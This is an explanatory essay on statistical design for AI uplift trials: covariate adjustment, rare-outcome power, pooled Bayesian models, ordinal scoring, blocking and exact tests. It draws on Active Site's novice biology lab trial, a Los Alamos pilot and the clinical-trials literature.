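Shao and colleagues also counted how often adjustment made a nonsignificant result significant, and how often it did the reverse. The table gives both figures for continuous outcomes, in that order. The last column shows how often the software failed to return a result for binary outcomes, first with all covariates and then with the standard set.

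| Method | Gained / lost, all covariates | Gained / lost, standard set | Failures, binary outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual regression | 17% / 4% | 6% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| Interacted regression | 12% / 7% | 6% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| Weighting | 6% / 6% | 6% / 2% | 3% / 0% |
| Logistic regression | not used | not used | 4% / 0% |
| Debiased machine learning | 7% / 4% | 6% / 4% | 12% / 8% |
| TMLE | 5% / 3% | 5% / 2% | 4% / 3% |

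The two percentages in a cell have different denominators. The 6% is a share of the results that were nonsignificant without adjustment, and the 2% is a share of those that were significant. If 100 of 400 comparisons had been significant without adjustment, these rates would mean that adjusting made 18 of the other 300 significant and two of the 100 nonsignificant.

Adjusting for the standard set of covariates changed few conclusions, and most of those changes were towards significance. Greater precision should have this effect when treatments work, but the true effects in these trials are unknown, so some of the newly significant results may be false positives. I would give little weight to the 17% figure for the usual regression with all covariates, because standard errors that are too small would also produce it.

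### Why machine learning did no better

Shao and colleagues suggest that clinical trials seldom have the kind of data that flexible models need. Outcomes often depend roughly linearly on a few baseline measurements, and a flexible model has to learn even that simple relationship from a small sample. Randomisation also reduces the need for elaborate models of confounding, where differences between the groups other than treatment affect the outcome. They note that simple regression often does as well as machine learning or better even in observational studies, where confounding is a bigger concern. They consider machine learning most useful for complex data and for estimating how effects differ between people.

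The comparison seems reasonably fair to machine learning. The researchers first tried nine algorithms separately, then combined the only three that improved precision in the median comparison (penalised regression, random forests and Bayesian trees) with ordinary regression models. However, they left every algorithm on its default settings, and tuning might have helped.

The failures on binary outcomes came mainly from rare events. If only two of the 30 people in a group have the event, and researchers split the group into five subsets of six for cross-fitting, there is a 17% chance that both events fall in the same subset. The model for that subset is then fitted to the other four, which contain no events. Logistic regression can fail with many covariates and few events, because many sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well. Ordinary linear regression never failed here, because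 it has an exact solution whenever there are enough people and no covariate duplicates the others.

### Choosing among 114 covariates

Some trials record more covariates than the team can use, and the team has no obvious short list. *COADVISE* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses covariates automatically and then adjusts for them. The paper recommends the lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. The analyst then refits the model without the penalty, using only the covariates that remain.

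In simulated trials with five useful covariates and 50 useless ones, the lasso and a variant of it were the most consistently precise of several selection rules. With only 40 people, though, the interacted regression still produced some wild estimates after lasso selection. Keeping just the one or three strongest covariates worked fairly well with 40 people but wasted information with 200.

Keeping every covariate with a correlation above 0.10 had the opposite problem, because a useless covariate passes that threshold by chance more than half the time in a sample of 40, compared with about 16% of the time in a sample of 200. Selecting covariates on which the groups differed significantly gave some of the lowest power at both sample sizes, about as low as no adjustment. That rule would have left out the forecasts in METR's trial.

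Liu and colleagues then applied the method to BestAIR, a trial of a breathing device for sleep apnoea. The outcome was average systolic blood pressure over 24 hours. The data covered 169 people and 114 covariates, but only 25 had complete records, so the researchers filled in the missing values with random forests.

| Analysis | Estimated effect (mmHg) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | −3.82 | 1.64 |
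| Usual regression, all covariates | −0.19 | not available |
| Interacted regression, all covariates | 48.68 | not available |
| Usual regression after lasso | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Interacted regression after lasso | −0.08 | 0.18 |

The interacted regression with all covariates estimated that the device raised blood pressure by almost 49 mmHg, which is absurd. With 114 covariates and fewer than 90 people in each group, its slopes have no unique solution. The lasso made the calculation possible, but its results are also hard to believe. Its standard error was 0.16, compared with 1.64 without adjustment, which implies that the chosen covariates explained about 99% of the variance in blood pressure. Blood pressure varies too much from day to day for measurements taken before treatment to predict it that well.

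The estimate also moved from a significant reduction to almost exactly zero. Chance imbalance would cause a shift that large only about 2% of the time. Some of the covariates may have been measured after treatment began, in which case adjusting for them would remove the effect itself, although Liu and colleagues state that all the covariates came from before assignment. Filling in so many missing values may also have made the outcome artificially predictable. Whatever the cause, an automatic rule depends on the list of covariates it receives, so someone has to check that list by hand.

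### The analyst's freedom to choose

"Researcher degrees of freedom" are the choices an analyst can make after seeing the data, and Kelly and colleagues list the choice of covariates among them. They are different from statistical degrees of freedom, which a regression uses up with each coefficient. An analyst who tries several sets of covariates and reports the best result will too often find effects that don't exist, even if each analysis is valid on its own.

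The table shows how many of 10,000 large trials would report a significant benefit from an AI system that makes no difference, calculated from the normal distribution. In the first row, the analyst has committed to a single analysis. In the other rows, the analyst tries every combination of the available covariates, which are uncorrelated with each other and together explain 36% of the variance, and reports the largest estimated benefit. Adjusting for a covariate raises the estimate only when the AI group started behind on it, so the analyst adjusts for exactly those covariates.

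| Covariates available | Correlation of each with the outcome | Possible analyses | Trials reporting a false benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | any | 1 | 250 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | about 360 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 16 | about 650 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 512 | about 1,100 |

With nine covariates, the search more than quadruples the rate of false claims. If the analyst would also publish a significant harm, the total doubles to about 22% of trials, instead of the nominal 5%. Recruiting more people doesn't lower this rate, because the imbalances and the standard error shrink together. In the earlier trial with 40 people, an analyst who searched nine covariates would report an average benefit of about 3.4 points for a system that has no effect.

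Nine covariates is not many for an uplift study, and the analyst also has to choose how to use each one. For example, an analyst can enter experience in years, as a logarithm or as two groups, or leave it out. Four covariates with four such options each allow 256 analyses, and the option to include interactions doubles that number.

Kelly and colleagues' stricter threshold of 0.5% for novel claims gives some protection. With nine covariates, the search would then produce about 170 false benefits in 10,000 trials. That is fewer than an analysis without the search produces at the usual 5% level, but about seven times the 25 it would produce at 0.5%.

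The remedy is to write down the analysis plan before anyone sees the outcomes, specifying the covariates, how to code each one, how to fill in missing values, the estimator and the type of standard error. Any single set of choices then has the nominal error rate, even if it turns out to be a poor one.

A team that can't decide on covariates in advance can commit to a rule for choosing them. *Automated, efficient and model-free inference for randomized clinical trials* (Van Lancker, Díaz and Vansteelandt, 2024) shows that such a rule can give valid standard errors in large samples, either with cross-fitting or when only a few covariates matter. The plan has to name the candidate covariates and the algorithm. If the algorithm splits the data at random, the plan should also fix the random seed so that the analyst can't rerun it until the answer looks good.

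Van Lancker and colleagues also show that, in large samples, cross-fitting is unnecessary if the analyst builds the prediction model without knowing who received which treatment, though the estimate may be less precise. In a study of 20 people, a model built that way can still absorb part of the treatment effect, as the earlier example of fitted weights showed.

### What regulators and the 2026 guidelines ask for

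According to the blog On Biostatistics, in *Final FDA Guidance "Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials"* (2023), the FDA's 2023 guidance accepts both adjusted and unadjusted analyses. However, Van Lancker and colleagues report that the FDA and its European counterpart both require drug companies to specify their covariates in advance.

The guidance treats linear and nonlinear models differently. As GMP Compliance's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials* explains, adding covariates to a nonlinear regression can change which effect it estimates. Suppose half the participants are novices, whose success rate rises from 10% to 25% with AI, and half are experts, whose rate rises from 50% to 75%. The odds of success triple in both groups, but the overall rate rises from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.3. A logistic regression would therefore estimate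 an odds ratio of 3 if it adjusts for expertise and 2.3 if it doesn't, even in a very large trial with perfect balance. The guidance suggests avoiding this problem by predicting everyone's outcome under both conditions and averaging the predictions for each condition. In this example, that gives an increase of 20 percentage points with or without adjustment.

Kelly and colleagues' guidelines for AI trials recommend that, before randomisation, researchers record participants' education and experience, their past use of AI tools and attitudes towards them, and their skill in the subject, including their performance on a task. The guidelines recommend using task performance as a covariate. Researchers should also register the analysis plan publicly, explain any departures from it, report how the result changes under different covariate adjustments, and label any unplanned analyses.

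A study can commit to one adjustment and still report alternatives. The problem in the table arises only when readers see the best of 512 results and don't know about the other 511. However, Kelly and colleagues have not tested whether studies that follow their guidelines produce more reliable results, and a small team may struggle to meet all 33.

A team that follows the advice on what to record could easily end up with 15 covariates for 40 people and be tempted to adjust for too many of them. It should name one or two, or a composite score, for the main analysis and use the rest to describe the sample.

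### Would an AI study gain as much?

Few of the 50 trials resemble an uplift study. One of the closest involved teaching 70 medical students to examine the heart and circulation. The 13.3% median is therefore weak evidence of how well covariates would predict performance on an AI-assisted task, which probably depends on whether the tasks differ.

When a study randomises varied tasks, as METR's developer trial did, differences in difficulty can create much of the noise. The share of variance that a difficulty rating explains is

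explained share = share of variance due to difficulty × (correlation of rating with true difficulty)²

If difficulty accounts for 60% of the variance and the ratings correlate at 0.7 with true difficulty, the ratings explain 29% of the variance, more than twice the medical median. If the tasks are so similar that difficulty accounts for only 10%, the same ratings explain 5%. The forecasts in METR's trial reduced the variance by about 23% on the log scale, which is between these two figures.

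When everyone does the same task, differences in task difficulty add no noise to the comparison. The useful covariates then describe people, as in medicine, but they may predict the outcome less well. Many clinical trials measure the outcome before treatment, and a patient's earlier blood pressure predicts their later blood pressure well. Someone who has never attempted a laboratory protocol has no earlier score on it. The nearest substitute is a pretest on a similar task, and a study that relies on self-reported experience instead could easily gain less precision from adjustment than the median trial did.

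## Rare successes and expertise scores in Active Site's laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, tested whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory training do laboratory work. The information it had about its 153 participants was mainly their self-reported experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 participants with AI succeeded at the main outcome (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

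That comparison had nine successes in total, too few for any choice of covariates to make it precise. On an easier task, which 95 people completed, a good covariate would have helped a little. The researchers gained more precision by pooling several tasks and by scoring partial progress, but both methods depend on assumptions that random assignment doesn't guarantee.

### What the trial could detect

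Everyone could search the internet, and the AI group could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on a warm-up task, three core tasks and one further task. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, and people who dropped out counted as failures.

Based on pilot simulations, the team expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power in a one-sided test for a benefit at the 5% level. The trial would also have produced about 45 successes, five times as many as it did.

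Other people's expectations were also too high. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate forecasts. They reported these in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column gives the approximate power of a 153-person trial if each prediction had been right.

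| Prediction | Success without AI | Success with AI | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 91% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 77% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 37% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 46% |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual rates, and a team that had believed them would have known that 153 people were too few.

The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by two and a half. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also acknowledges that one or two lucky participants can change the result. Given five successes in the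 group without AI, the AI group would have needed 13 to show a statistically significant benefit.

Hong and colleagues calculate the trial's remaining power for two odds ratios. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. Starting from the 6.6% success rate without AI, the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the rate to 12.3%, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to 17.4%. Because the tasks were harder than expected, even the planned effect, an odds ratio of 2.9, would have been harder to detect.

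The low success rate is still useful for planning. If the baseline success rate is 6.6%, a repeat trial of the same size would have about 86% power to detect an increase of 15 percentage points. One of the trial's senior authors puts its cost at $1.9 million and argues that it settled a disagreement about what novices can do without AI (METR, 2026).

### Why nine successes cannot support covariates

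When successes are rare, even an excellent covariate explains little of the variance. If a score divides participants into two equal halves and every success is in the upper half, the score explains p/(1 − p) of the variance, where p is the overall success rate. With a 50% success rate, it explains all of the variance, but with 9 successes among 153 people it explains only about 6%, because most people in the upper half also fail.

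The skills test from the 40-person trial has the same problem. It explained 36% of the variance in scores, but it explains only 9% of the variance in success if success means scoring in the top 6%. Adjusting for it would improve precision about as much as adding 15 people to Active Site's trial, but 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 would require about 630 people in total.

Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, might not produce an estimate. About 24 participants scored above 10 on the trial's 30-point survey of biology experience. Even if experience made no difference, there is about a one in five chance that none of the nine successes would come from those 24 people. A logistic regression comparing them with everyone else would then have no finite estimate for experience, because a more negative coefficient would always fit better. Adding an interaction between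 experience and AI access would make this problem worse, since the AI group's slope would depend on only four successes.

The standard error from a linear regression would depend heavily on nine people with very large residuals. Hong and colleagues sensibly used no covariates for the main comparison. They also replaced their planned large-sample test with Fisher's exact test before they knew who had been in which group.

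### Experience scores with little spread

The experience survey added up five ratings with equal weights, so it was already the kind of composite score that suits a small study. It was weak because the participants were too similar. The team excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less out of 30. The average score was 4.4 for participants without AI and 5.0 for those with it. On the items about cell culture, one of the core tasks, participants averaged about half a point out of 6.

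Statisticians call this restriction of range. Let ρ be the correlation between experience and the outcome in a broad population, and u the spread of experience in the study as a fraction of its spread in that population. If the relationship is linear with constant noise, then

explained share in the study = ρ²u² / (1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

With a correlation of 0.6 and half the usual spread, the explained share falls from 36% to 12%.

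Recruiting only beginners does not make a study less precise when the outcome is continuous. Choosing similar people removes some of the variation that adjustment would otherwise remove. In this example, the outcome's total variance falls by 27%, and the variance left after adjustment is the same in either population. For a yes-or-no outcome, recruiting only beginners can backfire by pushing the success rate close to zero.

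Cell culture was the only core task with enough successes to study what predicted them. The table shows how each score related to success on that task. The middle column gives the odds ratio for success per additional standard deviation on the score. The last column gives the factor by which AI's odds ratio changed with each additional standard deviation, so 1 means that AI's odds ratio was the same at every score.

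| Score | Odds ratio for success (95% interval) | Change in AI's odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | 1.02 (0.72 to 1.43) | × 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) |
| Experience with AI | 1.05 (0.75 to 1.48) | × 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 1.91 (1.24 to 2.94) | × 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) |

Biology experience didn't predict success. Even if its true odds ratio were at the top of the interval, it would explain only about 3% of the variance. Nonverbal reasoning was a better predictor, with odds ratios of 1.95 in the group without AI and 1.84 in the group with it. It explained about 8% of the variance, so adjusting for a score like this would help about as much as recruiting 9% more people.

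However, the team gave the reasoning test at the end of the study, when only 127 people took it, so it fails the requirement that a covariate be measured before assignment. Eight weeks in the laboratory probably didn't change anyone's reasoning ability much, but they did affect who was still there to take the test. The team also gave the experience surveys in the fifth session, after participants had started work with or without AI. Moving both before assignment would have taken little effort and given the team scores for nearly everyone.

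### What the interaction tests can tell

None of the interactions was significant, with p-values of 0.27 for biology experience, 0.12 for experience with AI and 0.90 for reasoning. Hong and colleagues correctly conclude that their analyses identified no subgroup with a substantially different effect, but the trial could have missed large differences. The interval for biology experience implies a standard error of about 0.35 on the log scale. The trial would have had 80% power only if each standard deviation of experience multiplied or divided AI's odds ratio by about 2.7, which is larger than AI's overall odds ratio of 1.8 on this task.

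The odds ratios linking reasoning test scores to success were almost equal with and without AI, and they did not differ significantly when compared directly. The association was significant without AI (p = 0.02) but not with AI (p = 0.075), and it would be a common mistake to treat that contrast as evidence that AI makes reasoning ability matter less.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the number of YouTube searches changed AI's effect, and whether heavier AI users did better within the AI group. Neither result was significant. Both behaviors occurred after assignment, so even significant results would have been hard to interpret. People who asked the models more questions may have been more diligent, or they may have been stuck.

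### Adjustment changes what an odds ratio measures

On cell culture, 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it. This is a difference of 13.6 percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.25 or an odds ratio of 1.79. Covariate adjustment affects the last of these differently from the other two. A logistic regression fits

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + βZ + γX

where p is the probability of success, Z is AI access and X is a covariate. The odds ratio for AI is exp(β), and it compares people with the same value of X. Without X in the model, it compares the two whole groups.

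In the earlier example with novices and experts, these two odds ratios were 3 and 2.3. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) lists the odds ratio and the hazard ratio as non-collapsible. Differences in means, differences in success rates and risk ratios are collapsible.

*The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) notes that adding any prognostic covariate changes the quantity being estimated. *Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference* (2025) points out that odds ratios adjusted for different sets of covariates are therefore not comparable. If one uplift study adjusts for experience and another for reasoning ability, their odds ratios could differ even if AI helped equally in both.

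Robinson and Jewell (1990) showed in *Some Surprising Results About Covariate Adjustment in Logistic Regression Models* that adjusting a logistic regression for a predictive covariate increases the standard error of the treatment coefficient but makes the test for an effect more powerful. The table shows both changes with 76 people in each group, half novices and half experts. The power is for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

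| Analysis | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate / standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds ratio, unadjusted | 0.85 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 70% |
| Log odds ratio, adjusted | 1.10 | 0.40 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Difference in success rates, unadjusted | 20 points | 7.8 points | 2.6 | 73% |
| Difference in success rates, adjusted | 20 points | 6.9 points | 2.9 | 83% |

Adjusting the odds ratio raises its standard error by 17%, but the estimate grows by 30%, so the test becomes more powerful. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) reports that researchers used to avoid adjusting logistic regressions because of the larger standard error. The two standard errors describe different quantities, so comparing them does not show which analysis is better. The tests are comparable because both odds ratios equal 1 when the treatment has no effect.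 This problem does not arise with a difference in success rates, because the adjusted and unadjusted analyses estimate the same 20-point difference.

### Averaging the predicted probabilities

Analysts who use a logistic regression can still report a difference in success rates. The FDA's guidance suggests averaging everyone's predicted probabilities under each condition and then comparing the averages, which statisticians call standardisation.

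The table applies it to an invented study of 60 people, half of them experienced. The success rates come from an example in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials*, but here 20 of the 30 experienced people happen to be assigned to the AI group, an unusually large imbalance.

| Participants | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Difference | Odds ratio |
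|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 5 of 10 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 points | 9 |
| Novices | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 40 points | 9 |
| Everyone, unadjusted | 7 of 30 (23%) | 23 of 30 (77%) | 53 points | 10.8 |
| Everyone, averaged predictions | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 5.4 |

The unadjusted difference of 53 points is too large because the AI group included more of the experienced participants. Logistic regression reproduces the success rates in the first two rows exactly. Half of the 60 participants are experienced, so the average prediction is (50% + 10%)/2 = 30% without AI and (90% + 50%)/2 = 70% with it. The difference is 40 points, the same as within each experience group. The adjusted odds ratio from the regression would be 9, which doesn't describe the change in the overall success rate.

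*Covariate adjustment in randomised trials* (2021) recommends either this method or weighting when the target is a difference in success rates. Logistic regression is a safe choice because its average prediction within each group always matches the group's actual success rate. In a large randomised study, the standardised difference is therefore correct even if the model is wrong about how the covariate relates to success.

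Standardisation would have been reasonable for Active Site's cell-culture task, but the main outcome had only nine successes, too few to fit the regression that standardisation requires. The choice between odds ratios would also have mattered less for such a rare outcome. If half the participants have a 3% chance of success, the other half have a 9% chance, and AI triples the odds for both, the overall odds ratio is 2.9, close to the 3 within each half.

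### Pooling five tasks

Hong and colleagues gained precision by analysing all five tasks together. Instead of 9 successes among 153 people, they could use 279 successes among 765 results. Their preferred model was a hierarchical Bayesian logistic regression, which has roughly this form for person i on task t:

log odds of success = aₜ + bₜZᵢ + uᵢ

Here aₜ is how easy the task is, bₜ is the effect of AI on that task and uᵢ is the person's general skill. The model treats the five effects as draws from one distribution and estimates its average and spread from the data. If a task has few successes, its own data give an imprecise estimate of the effect, so the model moves that estimate towards the average of the others, which is called partial pooling.

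For completing the three core tasks, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its prior assumptions are right. The direct comparison gave 0.79, so evidence from the other results moved the estimate from apparent harm to apparent benefit. On the log scale, the model's interval is about half as wide as the direct comparison's. Narrowing the direct interval that much would take nearly four times as many participants.

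The published headline figure of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, is instead the predicted risk ratio for new people on a new task of the same general kind. The model gives an 85.5% probability that this ratio is above 1, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

The skill term mainly prevents the model from treating five results from one person as if they came from five people. Unlike a covariate, it cannot adjust for a difference in skill between the groups. If the AI group happened to be more skilled, it would do better on every task, and the model could not separate that skill from the effect of AI. The term did improve predictions considerably in cross-validation, which suggests that participants differed in ways the experience survey missed.

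The warm-up task might have made a good pretest if everyone had done it before assignment. It would not qualify as a covariate when measured after assignment, because AI seems to have affected it. The median participant passed in about two days with AI and about three without.

Pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, nobody has reason to expect AI to help more with one task than with another. That is doubtful here, because Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that the models often gave wrong answers on molecular cloning, another core task. Five tasks also provide little information about how much the effect varies between them. In cross-validation, the hierarchical model predicted almost no better than one that estimated each task's effect separately, so the evidence for pooling is weak.

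The model also assumes that a person's results on different tasks are unrelated once it accounts for their skill and AI access. But participants had to succeed with cell culture before they could attempt virus production, the last core task. AI users completed virus production 1.54 times as often as the others. If everyone who completed virus production had first completed cell culture, the ratio among those who completed cell culture was only 1.23. The model may therefore double-count some of AI's benefit on cell culture as a benefit on virus production.

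The pooled analysis was post hoc: the researchers decided on it after finding that few people had succeeded. They compared four models and report similar pooled estimates from all four, which reduces the concern that they picked a favourable one. The estimate of 1.42 is still better used to plan the next trial than to test whether AI helped. A repeat trial could commit to the same model in advance.

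### Scoring progress instead of success

A yes-or-no outcome treats someone who fails at the last step like someone who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore also divided each of the four main tasks into five to seven steps and recorded the furthest step each person reached. They analysed each task with a proportional-odds model:

log odds of reaching step k or beyond = θₖ + βZ

Each step has its own difficulty θₖ, but AI multiplies the odds of reaching every step by the same factor, exp(β).

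For small effects, the precision of β is proportional to 1 − Σpₖ³, where pₖ is the share of people whose furthest point is level k. This quantity is 0.17 for a yes-or-no outcome with a 6% success rate, 0.75 for one with a 50% success rate, and 0.97 for six equally common levels. In the best case, 153 people scored on a six-level scale would therefore provide as much information as about 900 people scored only on whether they achieved the rare success.

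The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. The statistical model's estimated probability that AI improved progress was between 81% and 96% for each task. The count of 21 steps overstates the evidence, because someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps, so a small early lead can persist through the whole task.

The exception was the final step of molecular cloning, which 16% of AI users completed, compared with 18% of the others. Chance could easily explain this gap. But if AI helps people start a task without helping them finish it, the proportional-odds assumption is wrong, and a single odds ratio would overstate AI's effect on finishing, which is the outcome that matters most in a trial about the risk that novices could make a virus.

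An ordered scale also requires that anyone who reaches a higher step has met the lower ones. In virus production, 14 AI users met the criterion for success, but only 10 met the separate milestone that the team had registered as partial success, so at least four succeeded without meeting it. The finer scale used an easier version of the milestone, which avoided this contradiction.

Finally, the score for each step has to measure what it is meant to measure. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked one intermediate step of the cloning task against participants' notebooks. The original coding counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several options that happened to include the right ones, and the notebooks showed that only 33 used the right ones in their last attempt. The published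 recount covers only the AI group, so it is unclear whether the comparison with the other group would change. The final successes are less likely to have this problem, because assessors who didn't know which group participants were in checked them against fixed criteria.

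## Blocking, pairing and exact tests in a very small laboratory pilot

Active Site's 153 participants were too few for its main outcome, and a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory had only ten. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited employees with no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more. The p-values below come from Fisher's exact test.

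| Outcome | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.52 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Finished, with the product confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.00 |

The paper's text gives one extra success in the internet group on the second attempt, but its results table shows two. Only the table's figure matches the total of three.

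With one first-attempt success in the internet group, the difference would have been significant only if all five ChatGPT users had succeeded on their first attempt (p = 0.048). Even if the true success rates were 60% and 20%, a study this small would have only about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have made the groups more alike.

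Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study lacked power. They argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance at all, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record where participants go wrong and how they use the AI system. For example, in preliminary work with another version of ChatGPT, they saw volunteers get instructions from it to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. They also recommend tasks with independent segments, so that someone who fails one segment can still attempt the next.

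This is good advice for finding out how AI helps or misleads people, since one observed case can reveal a problem. But following it won't show whether people succeed more often with AI, which is usually the question in a risk assessment. Differences in aptitude are also a weak reason to give up on testing, because researchers can account for them when assigning people to groups.

### Balancing the groups in advance

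Suppose eight people each have an expertise score, built in one of the ways described earlier. The researchers put the four highest scorers in one block and the four lowest in another, then randomly give AI access to two people in each block. Without blocks, a random split into two groups of four would divide the high scorers evenly in only 36 of the 70 possible assignments. In 32 assignments, one group would get three of the high scorers, and in the other two, one group would get all four.

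Regression can correct for a three-to-one split, but the estimate is less precise than after an even split. The comparison among high scorers relies on a single person in one of the groups, so its variance is σ²(1/3 + 1) = 1.33σ², compared with σ²(1/2 + 1/2) = σ² after an even split. If all four high scorers are in one group, they can't be compared with high scorers in the other.

According to Branders and colleagues' formula, adjusting for one score after simple random assignment of n people multiplies the variance by (n − 3)/(n − 4) on average, before counting the gain from adjustment. This factor raises the variance by 25% with eight people, 17% with ten, 3% with 40 and 1% with 100. Perfect balance on the score between groups would avoid this increase.

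Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu (2012), in *Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, prove a similar result for groups of people. They compare blocking with post-stratification, which adjusts for the groups only after random assignment. The variances of the two differ by an amount proportional to 1/n². Since the variance itself is proportional to 1/n, blocking's relative advantage halves each time the sample doubles. In the paper's *Supplementary Material* (2012), they calculated variances for several invented experiments:

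| Experiment | Unadjusted | Adjusted afterwards | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people, four blocks that differ | 1.36 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 40 people, four identical blocks | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 100 people, four blocks that differ | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 200 people, 20 blocks on a useless covariate | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

In the first experiment, adjustment removes 26% of the variance and blocking removes about a third. Enlarging the third experiment to 800 people shrinks the gap between the two methods from 4% of the unadjusted variance to almost nothing. Blocking is also safer if the covariate turns out to be useless. In the second experiment, it raises the variance by 8%, while adjustment raises it by 20%.

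Researchers can combine blocking with regression adjustment. Liu and Yang (2019), in *Regression-adjusted average treatment effect estimates in stratified randomized experiments*, prove that in large samples, regression after blocking is at least as precise as blocking alone. Li (2025), in *Bridging Stratification and Regression Adjustment*, argues that blocking also protects a study against errors in the later adjustment. A small study could therefore use two coarse blocks and then adjust for the exact score.

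### Matched pairs

Researchers can make the blocks as small as possible by pairing people with similar scores and giving AI to one person in each pair. With k pairs, the variance of the estimated effect is

2σ²(1 − r)/k

where r is the correlation between partners' outcomes. If partners have identical scores and the score has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, r is 0.6² = 0.36. Pairing then removes 36% of the variance, the same share as the skills test in the 40-person trial.

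However, five pairs leave only 4 degrees of freedom, compared with 8 for ten unpaired people, so the t multiplier rises from 2.31 to 2.78. The interval is only about 4% narrower than with no pairing or adjustment. Simple random assignment followed by regression on the score would make it about 11% narrower than that same baseline, even after the loss of precision from chance imbalance. Pairing ten people therefore makes sense only if partners' outcomes are much more strongly correlated than they are here.

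Pairing can work better in larger studies. In *In Pursuit of Balance*, Bruhn and McKenzie simulated experiments on 30, 100 and 300 people or households, using real survey data from four countries. For Mexican workers' incomes, pairing on seven variables gave 76% power, compared with 58% for simple random assignment with regression on the same variables. For children's heights, pairing gave no clear advantage. With 300 people or households, the assignment methods performed similarly.

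The analysis has to account for the pairs or blocks used in the randomization. With 30 children in pairs and test scores as the outcome, Bruhn and McKenzie found that power was 32% if the regression included an indicator for each pair and 1.6% if it didn't. Leaving out the pair or block indicators makes standard errors too large on average, but in some trials it produces a smaller p-value, so a team should commit in advance to including them.

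Dropout is also a problem for matched pairs. In Active Site's study, 17% of participants missed the final reasoning test. If people dropped out at random at that rate, about 31% of pairs would lose at least one member. McKenzie later wrote a Development Impact post, *Why I am now more cautious about using or recommending matched pair randomisation*, whose full title recommends matched groups of four instead. If one person leaves a group of four, the other three still allow a comparison.

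### Counting the possible assignments

A randomisation test gets its p-value from the random assignment itself, so it doesn't need normally distributed outcomes or a large sample. Zhao and Ding (2020), in *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect*, describe the test and how to use covariates in it. The null hypothesis is that AI made no difference to anyone. If so, each person would have had the same score in either group, and the researchers can work out what every other assignment would have shown:

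1. Calculate the difference between the groups' averages.
2. List every assignment that the design could have produced.
3. Keep the scores fixed and recalculate the difference for each assignment.
4. Divide the number of differences at least as large as the real one, in either direction, by the number of assignments.

When the groups are equal in size, every assignment has a mirror image with the groups swapped. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2 divided by the number of assignments.

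| People | Design | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Four against four | 70 | 0.029 |
| 8 | Two blocks of four | 36 | 0.056 |
| 10 | Five against five | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | A block of four and a block of six | 120 | 0.017 |
| 10 | Five pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 12 | Three blocks of four | 216 | 0.009 |
| 12 | Six pairs | 64 | 0.031 |

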